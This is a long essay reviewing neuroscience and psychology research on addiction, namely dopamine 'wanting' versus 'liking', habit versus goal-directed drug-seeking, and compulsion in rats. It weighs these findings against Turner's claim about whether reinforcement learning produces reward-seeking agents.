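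Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, gave rats a toxin that destroyed up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and neostriatum, two brain regions that dopamine fibres reach. Rats with this damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food and starve unless someone feeds them. But they made the normal expressions of liking when sugar solution reached their mouths, and they still gaped at bitter quinine. After being trained to dislike a sweet taste, they gaped at that too. Diazepam, a sedative that makes food taste better to rats, increased their liking as usual.

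Raising dopamine had the opposite effect. In 1991 Berridge and Valenstein stimulated the same pathway in rats with electrodes. *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016) reports that the rats' motivation to eat quadrupled but their expressions of liking did not increase. Berridge and Robinson had expected dopamine to produce pleasure when they began this work, so the results are stronger evidence than if they had set out to prove the theory.

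Studies in people have also found that wanting can change without liking, which matters because a rat's reaction to sugar may be a poor guide to a person's reaction to cocaine. When researchers suppressed dopamine in volunteers, the volunteers wanted less cocaine or amphetamine but rated it as just as pleasurable. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, still give milkshakes normal pleasure ratings.

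Berridge's group has traced liking to a few small areas that they call hedonic hotspots. The one in a rat's nucleus accumbens is about a cubic millimetre, a tenth of the structure. Opioid and cannabis-like chemicals increase liking there, but dopamine does not. This suggests that heroin could increase both liking and wanting, and that the balance may differ from one drug to another.

The 1998 paper also concluded that animals don't need dopamine to learn about rewards. If that were true in general, dopamine would not be the brain's reinforcement signal, which would undermine an earlier step in the objection from addiction. But the rats had learned to dislike a taste, which is different from learning what to do, and the laser experiments showed that bursts of dopamine can teach an animal. Dopamine probably changes both what an animal will do in future and how strongly it wants things now.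 In the rule that trains Turner's robot, reward changes only what the robot will do in future.

### A repellent cue that became attractive

Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a cue's attraction has to come from past pleasure. They put a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as sea water, into rats' mouths through an implanted tube, and the rats reacted with disgust. Before each dose, a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound. A different lever and sound came before sugar, and a third lever predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

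The experimenters then gave the rats injections that imitated the body's signals of severe sodium shortage, a state that laboratory rats almost never experience. Once the injections had taken effect, the experimenters presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared. They sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they continued to ignore the third. Some days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the rats lost interest in the salt lever again. The experiment used only about a dozen rats, but essentially all of them showed the effect.

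A temporal-difference learner could not do this, because its estimate of the lever's value changes only after it tastes the salt, and the rats hadn't tasted the salt in their new state. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −1, the salt is now worth 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The learner's estimate rises to −0.8 after the first taste and becomes positive only after the seventh.

In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, the pull of a cue depends on what the animal has learned and also on its bodily state at the moment it meets the cue. This model covers salt appetite as well as the effect of amphetamine or earlier sensitization on a cue for sugar. A simplified version shows how the idea applies to drugs:

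pull of the cue = κ × V

Here V is learned value and κ is the current reactivity of the dopamine system. If V is 1 and sensitization raises κ from 1 to 3, the pull triples, although the person has learned nothing new about the drug and expects no more from it than before. In Redish's model, the pull can triple only if many more doses raise V. The salt experiment goes beyond the drug case because multiplying a negative V by a positive κ can never make it positive, so the rats' shortage of sodium must have changed the worth of salt itself.

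Other evidence suggests that it did. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the taste of salt suppressed dopamine cells in normal rats, but after sodium depletion it set off bigger peaks of activity in them than sugar had. In Mike Robinson and Berridge's experiment, the rats liked the salt when they finally tasted it again, making about 40 times as many expressions of liking as on any earlier day.

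The rats' new wanting was accurate, since they needed salt, approached a sign of it, and enjoyed it when it came. An animal that has learned that the lever means salt, and whose body values salt when short of sodium, could work out the lever's new worth without tasting salt again. The experiment is strong evidence that wanting can exceed learned value, but weaker evidence about addiction, where people want something that is bad for them and may not enjoy it. Robinson and Berridge extend the result to addiction by analogy. They suggest that if a need for salt can make a hated cue this attractive, a sensitized brain might have an even stronger effect on a cue that had always gone with something pleasant.

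### Animals drawn to the cue itself

The pull of a cue is easiest to see when it leads an animal away from the reward. In a common experiment, a rat sees a lever for a few seconds, and then food pellets drop into a dish somewhere else. The rat gets the food whatever it does. Some rats, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and sniff, press and bite it. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the dish and wait, and a third group does some of each.

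Sign-trackers and goal-trackers learn equally well that the lever predicts food, but *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) reports that their dopamine responses differ. In trained sign-trackers, dopamine surges when the lever appears, whereas in goal-trackers it hardly rises then and continues to respond to the food. If dopamine signaled only prediction error, the response should have moved to the lever in both groups. Blocking dopamine stops rats from becoming sign-trackers but leaves goal-tracking intact.

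Some researchers reconcile the two theories by suggesting that the rats learn in different ways. Sign-trackers would rely on model-free learning, in which dopamine's error signal gives the cue a value, while goal-trackers would rely more on a model of which events follow which. In 2023 Turner limited his claim to model-free training, so on this account the sign-trackers are closest to the learners he had in mind. They come to pursue the lever, which regularly accompanied reward, and don't seem to be after the food itself, let alone the dopamine.

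Sign-trackers also take more of a drug, are more likely to choose it over food, and relapse more readily when they meet a drug cue. They keep going to the lever even when the food becomes less palatable or stops coming. People sometimes behave similarly. Robinson and Berridge mention drug users who "chase ghosts", picking up pebbles that look like pieces of the drug.

Individual differences between rats may not fully explain how strongly a cue attracts them. In the salt experiment, rats that had been goal-trackers in an earlier test were as eager to approach the salt lever as the sign-trackers were. Uncertainty also makes a cue more attractive. A lever that brings food half the time attracts rats more than one that always does, which may help explain why gambling can be so hard to stop.

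### Parkinson's patients on dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, and untreated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. Many patients take dopamine agonists, medicines that act directly on dopamine receptors. On these medicines some patients develop strong new urges to gamble, shop, eat, use pornography or have sex, and the urges can become compulsive. In their 2024 review, Robinson and Berridge quote a figure of up to 45 per cent, which includes patients whose strong new urges have not taken over their lives.

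Patients who take another medicine, L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, sometimes crave the medicine. They take much more than their doctors prescribe and may visit several neurologists to get it. Studies have found that the craving can continue, and even grow, just after a dose, although early reports assumed that it came only as the medicine wore off. These patients do not necessarily enjoy L-dopa more than others do. In a scanning study, the amount of dopamine that L-dopa released correlated with how much they reported wanting the medicine but not with how much they liked it.

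Patients who develop compulsions on dopamine drugs are some of the best human evidence for the theory, because they did not start taking the drugs for fun and need not come from circumstances in which addiction is common. Raising dopamine activity also doesn't make all of them pursue the same thing. One patient gambles, another overeats, and a third wants more L-dopa. What they pursue presumably depends partly on what they already cared about and on the cues around them. The theory doesn't yet explain what makes only some patients vulnerable.

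### Looking for sensitization in people

Most of the early evidence for sensitization came from rats that became more active with each dose of a stimulant. In people the evidence is mixed. Even modest oral doses of amphetamine can sensitize the dopamine system in volunteers with no history of drug use. Among cocaine users who were not dependent, those who had used more cocaine over their lives had a larger rise in dopamine when they snorted it. This correlation may arise because people whose dopamine rises more are keener on cocaine.

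Many studies have also found that pictures of drugs, or of other people taking them, set off more activity in the relevant brain regions of addicted people. Most of these studies used functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen and gives only indirect evidence about dopamine. More direct scans show that dopamine rises in response to drug cues, and people with a larger rise report more craving.

Other studies, however, have found that when addicted people took a stimulant such as amphetamine in the scanner, their dopamine sometimes rose less than other people's. Berridge and Robinson replied in 2016 that their theory mainly concerns the response to cues, and that the weak responses are usually to the drug itself. This is only a partial answer, because their own summaries of the theory begin with an increase in the dopamine that the drug releases.

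Opioids raise the most serious doubts about the incentive-sensitization theory. Robinson and Berridge (January 2026) describe the critics' evidence in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* In one study, 50 milligrams of injected heroin gave people addicted to it a euphoric high but had no measurable effect on dopamine. A second study by the same group got the same result and found that expecting heroin did not release dopamine either. David Nutt and colleagues concluded that dopamine is central to stimulant addiction but has a less important role, if any, in addiction to opiates and cannabis.

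Robinson and Berridge reply that the scans are insensitive. The scans measure how far dopamine displaces a radioactive tracer from receptors, and it may take a fivefold rise in dopamine to displace 10 per cent of the tracer. A scan of healthy people who had used opioids without becoming dependent found that morphine displaced 8 to 9 per cent, which some critics call very small but which may reflect a large release of dopamine. The scans that found nothing involved people who had used heroin for about a decade, and took place 24 hours after their last dose of methadone, so tolerance may have hidden the sensitization. Similarly, in rats, researchers who tested soon after long daily access to cocaine missed a sensitization that others found 30 days later.

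Their other reply is that being in a scanner may reduce drug users' craving. Smokers who work as flight attendants typically feel little craving on a long flight until the landing is near, because they know they can't smoke on board. In support of this reply, cocaine users who prepared the drug with their own routine and equipment showed sensitized dopamine responses, while users without the equipment did not.

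Each of these replies has some evidence behind it. Together they make the theory hard to refute, because a negative scan might only reflect the timing, the setting or the choice of participants. A fair test would be to scan former heroin users after several weeks without opioids, with familiar cues around them. If their dopamine response were still no larger than other people's, it would be hard to maintain that the theory covers heroin.

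The heroin scans do support the theory's claim that dopamine isn't pleasure, since the users felt euphoria without any detectable dopamine release. In the morphine study, the people with the larger dopamine response reported less of a high. So the evidence for this claim is stronger than the evidence that sensitized dopamine explains every addiction.

### What the wanting is aimed at

The third premise of the objection from addiction is that addicted people pursue reward itself. If reward means pleasure, these findings are strong evidence against this premise, at least for the people the theory describes. The premise is no more plausible if reward means the value a person expects. An agent that ranks its options by predicted reward should want the drug as much as it expects to gain from it, but a sensitized person may expect little and still feel drawn to it. The remaining possibility is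 that reward means the dopamine signal.

A defender of Turner can say that dopamine causes the wanting but isn't what anyone wants. Signals in their bodies made the sodium-deprived rats want salt, but the rats weren't after the signals. In a more extreme case, experimenters used laser light to stimulate the amygdala, a region that can drive the wanting system, whenever a rat touched a rod that gave it mild shocks. Normal rats avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but the stimulated rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. When the same stimulation was paired with sugar, rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and they did the reverse when it was paired with cocaine. In each case the rats became attached to a particular thing in the world, as Turner would expect.

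Someone who accepts the objection will answer that every touch of the rod also brought the stimulation, so perhaps the rat was seeking the stimulation. The rats also sought out cues associated with the shocks, which fits an attraction to the rod a little better but does not rule out that they were seeking the stimulation.

Robinson and Berridge discuss an experiment on cocaine users that gives the objection stronger support. The users could press one button for cocaine or another for salt water. On one day the dose of cocaine was so low that they felt nothing and their heart rate and blood pressure did not change. They said both buttons gave them a placebo, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine they could not feel, but not for a placebo.

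With pleasure and conscious expectation ruled out, the main remaining difference between the buttons was the drug's effect on the brain. By Turner's definition, which concerns only choices, these people look like small-scale reward optimizers. They chose the option with the signal over the one without it, and could not have given any other reason for doing so.

But ordinary reinforcement would produce the same behaviour, as it does in the litter robot. The experiment shows that behaviour can follow the drug's effect on the brain without awareness, but not that the users would abandon the button, or cocaine, for another source of the same effect.

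Patients who crave L-dopa are the closest thing in this literature to people who want dopamine for its own sake. They seek out a substance that the brain turns into dopamine, want it even when they already have plenty, and do not necessarily enjoy it more than other patients do. Patients who start gambling while taking dopamine agonists are harder to reconcile with the objection. Their tablets stimulate dopamine receptors directly, so if the patients wanted that stimulation, one would expect them to ask for more tablets rather than gamble.

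## Habit and deliberate choice in drug-seeking

The volunteers who kept pressing a button for cocaine they could not feel may have been acting from habit, without any goal. Repetition can turn an action into a habit, something a person does because the situation triggers it, and regular drug use involves a lot of repetition. Reward might be the goal of people who take drugs for what they expect to get, but not of people who take them purely from habit. Psychologists have argued for about twenty years over whether habit or deliberate choice better describes addiction.

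### The outcome-devaluation test

In the technical sense, an action is goal-directed if it depends on what the animal knows the action will bring and on how much the animal wants that result now. A habit depends on neither. It is a learned link between a situation and a response. Past rewards strengthened the link, but it contains no information about them.

*Bad habits–good goals?* (Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2024) traces the usual test for telling habit from deliberate choice to the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter then puts the rat off the food, either by letting it eat its fill or by following the food with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers food. If it presses less than a rat that was not put off the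 food, its pressing was goal-directed. If it presses just as much, the pressing was a habit. The experimenter has to withhold food during the test because a rat that tasted the food after each press could unlearn the habit.

*Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine* (Root, Fabbricatore et al., 2009) applied the test to cocaine. Fourteen rats pressed a lever for intravenous cocaine for nearly six hours a day over three weeks, and a tone signalled when a press would bring an infusion. Seven rats then received cocaine and lithium chloride on the same day, so they came to associate the drug with sickness. The other seven received the two on separate days. After thirty days without cocaine, all the rats returned to the chambers where they had learned to press the lever.

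In the first hour, when the lever was available but no tones played, rats that had learned to associate cocaine with sickness pressed at about the same rate as the others. By the logic of the test, this pressing was habitual. Over the next two hours, tones played but no cocaine followed, and the rats that associated cocaine with sickness pressed less than the others, so their response to the tones was goal-directed.

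Root and colleagues think that the rats treated the lever and the tone differently because the tone predicted cocaine much better. Late in training, the rats responded to about 76 of every 78 tones, so an infusion nearly always followed a tone. They pressed the lever about 33 times for each infusion and spent most of the day in the chamber without taking any cocaine. The tone would therefore have brought the drug to mind, while the lever and the chamber would not. This explanation fits experiments with food, in which rats form habits more readily when the food depends on how much time has passed than when it depends on how often they press.

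The evidence for the habit half of this result is thin because it rests on finding no difference between two groups of seven rats. Root and colleagues acknowledge that both groups may have pressed a lot in the first hour because they were back in a chamber they had once lived in. Although the sickness had weakened the effect of the tone, the rats that had connected cocaine with sickness took as much as the rest the next day, when pressing brought cocaine again.

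### Stored values and plans

The distinction resembles the one between model-free and model-based learning. A model-free learner of the temporal-difference kind relies on a stored value, which only new experience can correct. A model-based learner works out the value when it needs it, from what it expects to happen and what that is worth now:

value of pressing = sum over results of (chance of the result × its present worth)

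Suppose a press always brought a drug worth 1, and after the sickness the drug is worth −1. The model-based rat calculates 1 × (−1) = −1 and doesn't press. The model-free rat still has a stored value of 1, because it hasn't pressed the lever since the sickness. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no drug arriving during the test, its stored value falls to 0.9 after one press and 0.81 after two. It would fall the same way in a model-free rat that never got sick, so the two rats would behave the same.

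A stored value is an estimate of reward, even if outdated, whereas a habit in Dickinson's sense contains no estimate. Turner's litter robot learns something closer to a habit, since training by REINFORCE leaves it with probabilities of acting but no values. Ersche (2024) also warns, in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, that model-free learning has been a poor measure of habit in people.

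Many human studies still use it, through the two-step task. On each trial, a person picks one of two options. One leads to a pair of yellow boxes 70 per cent of the time and a pair of green boxes 30 per cent of the time, and the other has the odds reversed. The person then opens one of the boxes, which may contain a reward. Suppose the option that usually leads to yellow leads to green this time, and the green box contains a reward. A model-free learner repeats the choice because it was rewarded, although this gives only a 30 per cent chance of reaching green again. A planner switches to the other option, which gives a 70 per cent chance.

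### From choice to habit to compulsion

In 2005 the Cambridge neuroscientists Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins proposed a theory of addiction based on the distinction between habit and deliberate choice. In their theory, people first take a drug deliberately, for its effects. With repetition, seeing the drug or the places where they use it begins to trigger drug-seeking directly. In some people the habit then becomes a compulsion that continues despite serious harm.

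Each step has a counterpart in the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex. Its lower, or ventral, part contains the nucleus accumbens. According to Ersche, a person relies on the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex while learning an action and its results. Once the action is routine and its results are predictable, the upper, or dorsal, striatum takes over, together with sensory and motor areas of the cortex. Drugs and stress speed up this change, and people with weak prefrontal control find the resulting habits hard to stop. Ersche stresses that most people can break a habit, and that only 15 to 20 per cent of drug users are thought to become addicted.

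Experiments on rodents support the learning part of this account. Giannone and colleagues report that animals form habits sooner when researchers switch off the inner part of the dorsal striatum, and that animals with damage to its outer part stay goal-directed even after long training. The anatomy also allows such a shift because the striatum and the midbrain's dopamine cells connect in overlapping loops that run from the lower, inner part of the striatum towards the upper, outer part.

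It is harder to establish whether drugs are especially likely to produce habits. In *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, the psychologist Hogarth (2020) found four studies in which rats worked for both a drug and food. In all four, devaluing the food reduced food-seeking, but devaluing the drug did not reduce drug-seeking. Hogarth calls these studies the core evidence for the habit theory. In eight of eleven other studies, long exposure to a drug made rats' food-seeking habitual too, though it isn't clear how a habit of seeking food would lead to addiction.

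Hogarth's main objection is that nearly all the habits in animal studies appear when a rat has a single lever. Rats with two levers for different rewards usually stay goal-directed. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* (2016), for example, rats given cocaine before they learned two actions for two rewards adjusted normally when one reward lost its value. People have many options, so Hogarth thinks the two-lever experiments are the better guide to human behavior.

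Having a choice does not always make rats goal-directed. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* (2020), rats preferred saccharin to cocaine and kept choosing saccharin out of habit after the experimenters devalued it, so in this case habit kept them away from the drug.

Rats also differ in whether their drug-seeking becomes habitual. In *Assessment of Cell-Type-Specific Excitatory Synaptic Strength in the Dorsolateral Striatum* (2026), 32 male rats went through the same cocaine training. When the experimenters devalued the final step that delivered the drug, 17 rats cut back their seeking enough to count as goal-directed, 12 counted as habitual, and 3 fell in between. So the theory seems to describe only some animals, even under identical conditions.

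### Carrots, sticks and cocaine users

The best-known human evidence for the theory comes from an experiment that Karen Ersche and her colleagues published in 2016. They compared 72 people with cocaine dependence, all still using the drug, with 53 people who had no history of chronic drug or alcohol abuse. *How cocaine addiction can change the brain*, from Science in the Classroom, reproduces the paper with explanatory notes.

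In one task, participants learned by trial and error which response to each animal picture earned points towards money. A correct response also brought up a second animal picture. The cocaine users learned less well than the controls. The experimenters then announced that some of the second pictures no longer earned points, and told participants to respond only for those that still did. The cocaine users responded more often than the controls for pictures that had lost their value (p < 0.001), but the two groups responded about equally for pictures still worth points (p = 0.52).

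The cocaine users also did worse on a control task that tested memory and self-restraint. When the researchers allowed for this, the difference in habitual responding shrank but did not disappear (p = 0.004).

In another task, a picture warned of an electric shock to the left or right wrist, and participants could prevent it by pressing a pedal on the same side within three-quarters of a second. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist and made sure participants knew it was safe. The cocaine users prevented fewer shocks than the controls throughout, although their skin responses showed that they had learned to fear the pictures. But they did not press the pedal for the disconnected wrist more than the controls, even after extra training. Cocaine users therefore seemed prone to habits when working for points but not when avoiding shocks. Ersche's team suggested that they lacked the motivation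 to avoid harm, perhaps because of reduced dopamine function.

Cocaine addiction explained about 13 per cent of the variation in habitual responding for points. Adding personal traits, stress and learning to the analysis raised this to 31 per cent. The strongest predictors were poor learning during training and many stressful life events. The researchers said that the habits might be a by-product of weak goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habit learning.

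Neither task involved cocaine, so the experiment can test whether people with cocaine dependence form habits easily in general, but not whether their cocaine use is a habit. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* (van Timmeren and Clark, 2026) calls such tests domain-general and contrasts them with domain-specific tests, which use cues or outcomes from the addiction itself. A general readiness to form habits might help explain who becomes addicted, but it would affect everyday habits such as tooth-brushing as much as drug use.

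### Hogarth's case against habit

In 2020 Hogarth collected every human devaluation study of drug users he could find, which gave eleven tests in seven papers. The table groups them by what the participants were working for.

| Working for | How it lost its value | Participants | Tests | Sign of habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or chocolate points | Smoking to satiety, health warnings or nicotine spray | Young smokers | 3 | None, however dependent the smoker |
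| Food or drink points | Eating or drinking to satiety | Young smokers, people in treatment | 3 | None |
| Avoiding a shock or unpleasant noise | Disconnecting its source | Cocaine users, heavy smokers | 2 | None |
| Points attached to pictures | Announcing that a picture no longer earns points | Alcohol-dependent people, cocaine users, heavy smokers | 3 | Yes, though among smokers only in the more dependent |

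Eight of the eleven tests gave the habit theory no support, including the shock task from Ersche's own experiment. Hogarth attributes the other three results to participants' poor knowledge of the task. The groups that looked habitual gave less accurate answers when asked which picture went with which response or result, while drug users in the other eight tests answered accurately. Someone who never learned which response leads to which result can't know which response to stop making when a result loses its value. The groups that looked habitual were also less sure which response went with which picture, the link that makes up a habit. Hogarth concludes that they probably hadn't engaged with the task, for instance because they had little motivation.

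All three positive results also come from one type of task, in which points are attached to pictures. This may be the only type sensitive enough to detect habits, or it may be the type people do worst on when they aren't paying attention. The results in the table fit either explanation.

Results on the two-step task were also mixed. In four of nine tests, drug users, or the more dependent among them, reportedly relied less on planning, but one of those effects disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how fast participants think. None of the nine tests measured whether participants had understood the task. For gambling, van Timmeren and Clark found three studies in which gamblers planned less than other people. But when 30 regular slot-machine players did the task in both a casino and a café, they planned more in the casino, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

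Hogarth's more direct evidence comes from tests that devalue the drug itself. Smokers who had just smoked, read health warnings or taken nicotine through the nose immediately chose tobacco less often. No choice was rewarded during the test, so the change must have come from what they expected tobacco to be worth. *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards* (2020) reports that in all four studies that checked, the more dependent participants responded to devaluation as much as the less dependent ones.

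These tests also have a weakness, because the smokers had only recently learned to press keys for tobacco points. Habits take time to form, so a newly learned response in a laboratory may well be goal-directed even in a person who lights a cigarette on leaving the office without thinking about it. Neither Hogarth's evidence nor Ersche's includes a devaluation test of the actions people have used for years to get and take drugs.

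Hogarth has another argument, which doesn't depend on laboratory tasks. In this theory, habits weaken once the animal experiences the devalued outcome, and rats stop working for a devalued drug as soon as pressing the lever delivers it again. Drug users experience the drug every time they take it, so if it had become worthless to them, the habit should fade. Habit alone therefore can't explain years of use that a person no longer wants, which is why Everitt and Robbins need a further stage in which experience no longer changes the response.

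### Replies and newer tests

In her 2024 defence, Ersche objects that Hogarth compared studies qualitatively rather than in a meta-analysis. This is a fair complaint, because several of the studies were small, and a null result from a small study does not cancel a positive result from another. She also cites studies that link the strength of habits to the severity of addiction, and says the theory never required all drug use to be habitual. Someone may take a drug from habit in the same setting every day, but act deliberately when an unexpected chance to take it arises.

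Hogarth (2024), in *Motivated reasoning and scientific racism in compulsion theory of human addiction*, raised his count to 15 tests, of which 3 support the habit theory. He also criticized the 2016 analysis for entering drug use before stress and learning, so that drug use was the first factor used to explain the results. He presumes its effect would have vanished in the reverse order, but he did not run that analysis. He compares researchers who blame poor scores on addiction before accounting for poverty and stress to those who once attributed IQ differences to race.

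Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025), in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*, reject that comparison, partly because they don't regard habits as an intellectual impairment. People need habits to drive a car while holding a conversation. They agree with Hogarth that addicted people have not generally lost the ability to act on goals, and with Ersche that drug use itself can become habitual. They see habit and deliberate choice as two ends of a scale, not as separate systems. *Does compulsion explain addiction?* (Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which habitual responding predicted relapse among detoxified drinkers only if the drinkers also expected a lot from alcohol. If that finding holds up, habit and expectation work together in relapse, and it is a mistake to ask which one causes it.

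Two newer studies bear on Hogarth's argument about knowledge. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) found that people kept responding for devalued outcomes even though they knew well which outcomes went with which cues, so such errors don't always come from confusion. The study was about habits in general, so it doesn't show that drug users' errors have the same cause. *Left Ventral Caudate Functional Connectivity* (Fisher-Fox, Dzemidzic and colleagues, 2025) linked habitual responding to alcohol use and traced part of the link to the connections of a region in the lower striatum. Everitt and Robbins's theory would predict a region higher up and further out.

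Researchers have also had trouble producing habits in people at all. Giannone and colleagues describe a large study that used several devaluation procedures and failed to show that longer training makes people more habitual, which is the theory's most basic prediction. So a negative result in drug users may be due as much to the tests as to addiction itself. Current evidence doesn't clearly show that addicted people form habits more easily than others, and whether their drug use is habitual remains open.

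### Taking drugs to feel better

Hogarth's own theory is that people who become addicted value the drug more than others do, and will pay more for it or more often choose it over food or money. He also proposes that some of them find it relieves distress, so when they feel bad, the value they expect from the drug rises sharply and for a while outweighs their job, their family or their wish to quit. "Negative affect" in the title of his review covers depression, anxiety, pain and the effects of trauma as well as withdrawal.

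He relies heavily on an experiment with smokers. They learned to choose between tobacco points and food points, then smoked until they had had enough. The experimenters put some in a good mood and others in a bad one, then tested their choices without giving any rewards. Smokers in a good mood chose tobacco less than before, as one would expect of people who had just smoked. In the bad-mood group, those who reported feeling worse chose it more. In a similar experiment, drinkers read a depressing or cheerful statement before each choice, and the depressing statements led people who said they drank to cope to choose alcohol more. Rats in heroin withdrawal also immediately sought heroin more in a test that gave them none.

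About thirty questionnaire studies of students, prisoners, veterans, homeless women and other groups fit this picture. In each, using drink or drugs to cope statistically accounted for at least part of the link between psychological troubles and the severity of addiction. Most of the studies questioned people only once, so they can't show which came first. In some laboratory studies, heavily dependent drinkers responded more to stress or low mood than other drinkers did, but in a larger number they did not. Hogarth takes this to mean that distress matters mainly for people with psychiatric symptoms or a habit of drinking to cope, and that placing a high value on the drug explains more of addiction in general.

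Robinson and Berridge object that if withdrawal explained addiction, detoxification would cure most addicts. That objection has less force here, because a clinic can end a person's withdrawal in a few weeks and still leave them with the same depression, debts or memories of abuse.

Habit theorists have themselves moved some way towards explaining drug use by relief. Robinson and Berridge describe a dispute over why an addictive habit should feel like something the person must do, when most habits don't. Robbins suggested that the feeling may be a rationalization of behaviour that isn't really motivated, like the tics of Tourette syndrome. Robinson and Berridge doubt that anyone experiences relapse as a tic. The comparison is also strained because buying an illegal drug usually takes money, travel and planning. Other researchers propose that leaving the action undone causes distress, and that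 people take the drug to end it. If so, the user gains something from taking the drug, and relief may be their goal.

### Habits, goals and Turner's claim

If addiction is mainly habit, it is weak evidence against Turner's claim. Reward has strengthened the person's response to certain situations, and the person now makes that response when those situations come up, without aiming at anything. The network that kept pulling the left arm of the slot machine after the payout had moved behaved the same way. A reward optimizer, as Turner defines it, would take the reward and skip the task, whereas an agent acting from habit does the task even when the reward is gone.

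An addict driven wholly by habit would be evidence for Turner's view that reinforcement need not produce a desire for reward. But Turner also thinks that people come to care about things such as friends and dogs, and a habit that only links a situation to a response does not involve caring about anything. Such an addict would therefore not be evidence that reinforcement produces other desires instead.

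If Hogarth is right, addicted people do have a target, and the devaluation tests give some clues to what it is. Nasal nicotine made smokers choose tobacco less, even though it involves no smoking, so part of what they wanted was presumably the effect of nicotine or relief from withdrawal. Health warnings also reduced their tobacco choices, so they were weighing what smoking would do to them.

Wanting relief is harder to reconcile with Turner's claim than wanting a cigarette, because someone who drinks to quiet their distress is aiming at a change in their own state, which is close to what most people mean by reward. But relief is not the dopamine signal, and people without an addiction want it too. They take painkillers, go for walks and phone friends for relief, and nobody calls them reward optimizers. The drinker differs from them in what they are willing to give up for it.

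Turner's 2023 note, which limits the essay to model-free training, further complicates the objection. Habitual drug-taking, which model-free learning would explain, has no target. Deliberate drug-taking has one, but it involves planning, which the note leaves outside the claim. An objector can answer that planners have to get their goals from somewhere. On Hogarth's account, people learn what a drug is worth to them by taking it, often while miserable. That experience would then have taught them to plan for a state of their own, which is closer to reward than the pizza eater's friends and shops are.

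## Compulsion, and drug use that yields to alternatives

Whether drug-taking begins as a habit or as a deliberate choice, most people stop or cut back when it does them too much harm. Some continue even after losing a job, a marriage or their health, and many researchers treat this persistence, which they call compulsion, as the defining feature of addiction. How often compulsion develops matters to the objection from addiction because Turner's claim concerns what reinforcement produces by default. If only some of the people whose learning signal a drug has raised become compulsive, something besides that signal must explain the difference.

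### A disputed word

In animal experiments, compulsion means that an animal keeps taking or seeking a drug despite punishment, usually a mild shock to the feet. Lüscher, Robbins and Everitt (2020), in *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, distinguish compulsive taking, such as injecting a drug that is at hand, from compulsive seeking, such as running risks to find a drug that isn't there yet. They think the two may depend on different brain circuits. Most of the shock experiments test taking, because the shock comes with the drug itself.

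In everyday speech, "compulsion" also implies that the person can't do otherwise, and some authors reject the word for that reason. The philosopher Hanna Pickard argued in *The Purpose in Chronic Addiction* (2012) that addicted people choose drugs as a means to something they have reason to want, often relief from distress. The shock test can't settle this, because loss of control is only one possible explanation for persistence under punishment. Suppose a shock has a value of −3 to an animal. The animal should keep pressing if it values the drug at 5 and stop if it values it at 2, and in neither case has it lost control.

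### Rats that meet three criteria

Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for addiction-like behavior in the rat*, tested whether rats become addicted or merely take drugs. For three months, rats could get cocaine injections by poking their noses through a hole. CBS News reported at the time that earlier animal studies had normally lasted 10 to 30 days.

The researchers scored each rat on three measures modelled on the criteria psychiatrists use: how much it kept poking when a signal showed that no cocaine was available, how many pokes it would make for a single injection as the number required rose, and whether it continued when a shock came with the drug. About 17 per cent of the rats scored high on all three, and only after long exposure. Oxford University Press's *Animal models of compulsive cocaine use* reports that the rats that relapsed most readily, returning to poking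 after five days without cocaine, had worked harder for the drug and put up with more shocks.

Later studies found similar proportions. In *[18F]-Fluorodeoxyglucose-Positron Emission Tomography in Rats with Prolonged Cocaine Self-Administration*, 8 of 43 rats met all three criteria and 15 met none. In *Pavlovian to Instrumental Transfer Responses Do Not Correlate With Addiction-Like Behavior*, 7 of 36 met all three and 11 met none.

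The estimate that about a fifth of rats are prone to addiction depends partly on where the researchers set the cut-off. In the study of 43 rats, a rat met a criterion if it scored above the 60th percentile of its own group, so about 40 per cent of the rats would have met each criterion however mild their behaviour. If the three measures were unrelated, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent, would have met all three by chance, which is fewer than three rats. Eight did, so the measures are correlated, and a rat that ignores shocks also tends to work hard for cocaine.

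*Large-scale characterization of cocaine addiction-like behaviors* (2024) also found that the measures are correlated. It tested twelve groups of 46 to 60 rats and treated rising intake, resistance to punishment and willingness to work as signs of a single underlying trait. After two weeks of six-hour daily sessions, about 20 per cent of the rats still took very little cocaine while the rest took much more, so moderate intake was the exception.

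The amount of cocaine a rat has taken does not reliably distinguish addiction-like rats from the others. In the study of 43 rats, those that met all three criteria had taken no more cocaine over all of training than those that met none (p = 0.84), although in the study of 36, the addiction-like rats were taking more by the last sessions. Under Redish's model, rats with the same history should be equally attached to cocaine unless they differ in how strongly they respond to it or how fast they learn.

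### Mice that switch on their own dopamine cells

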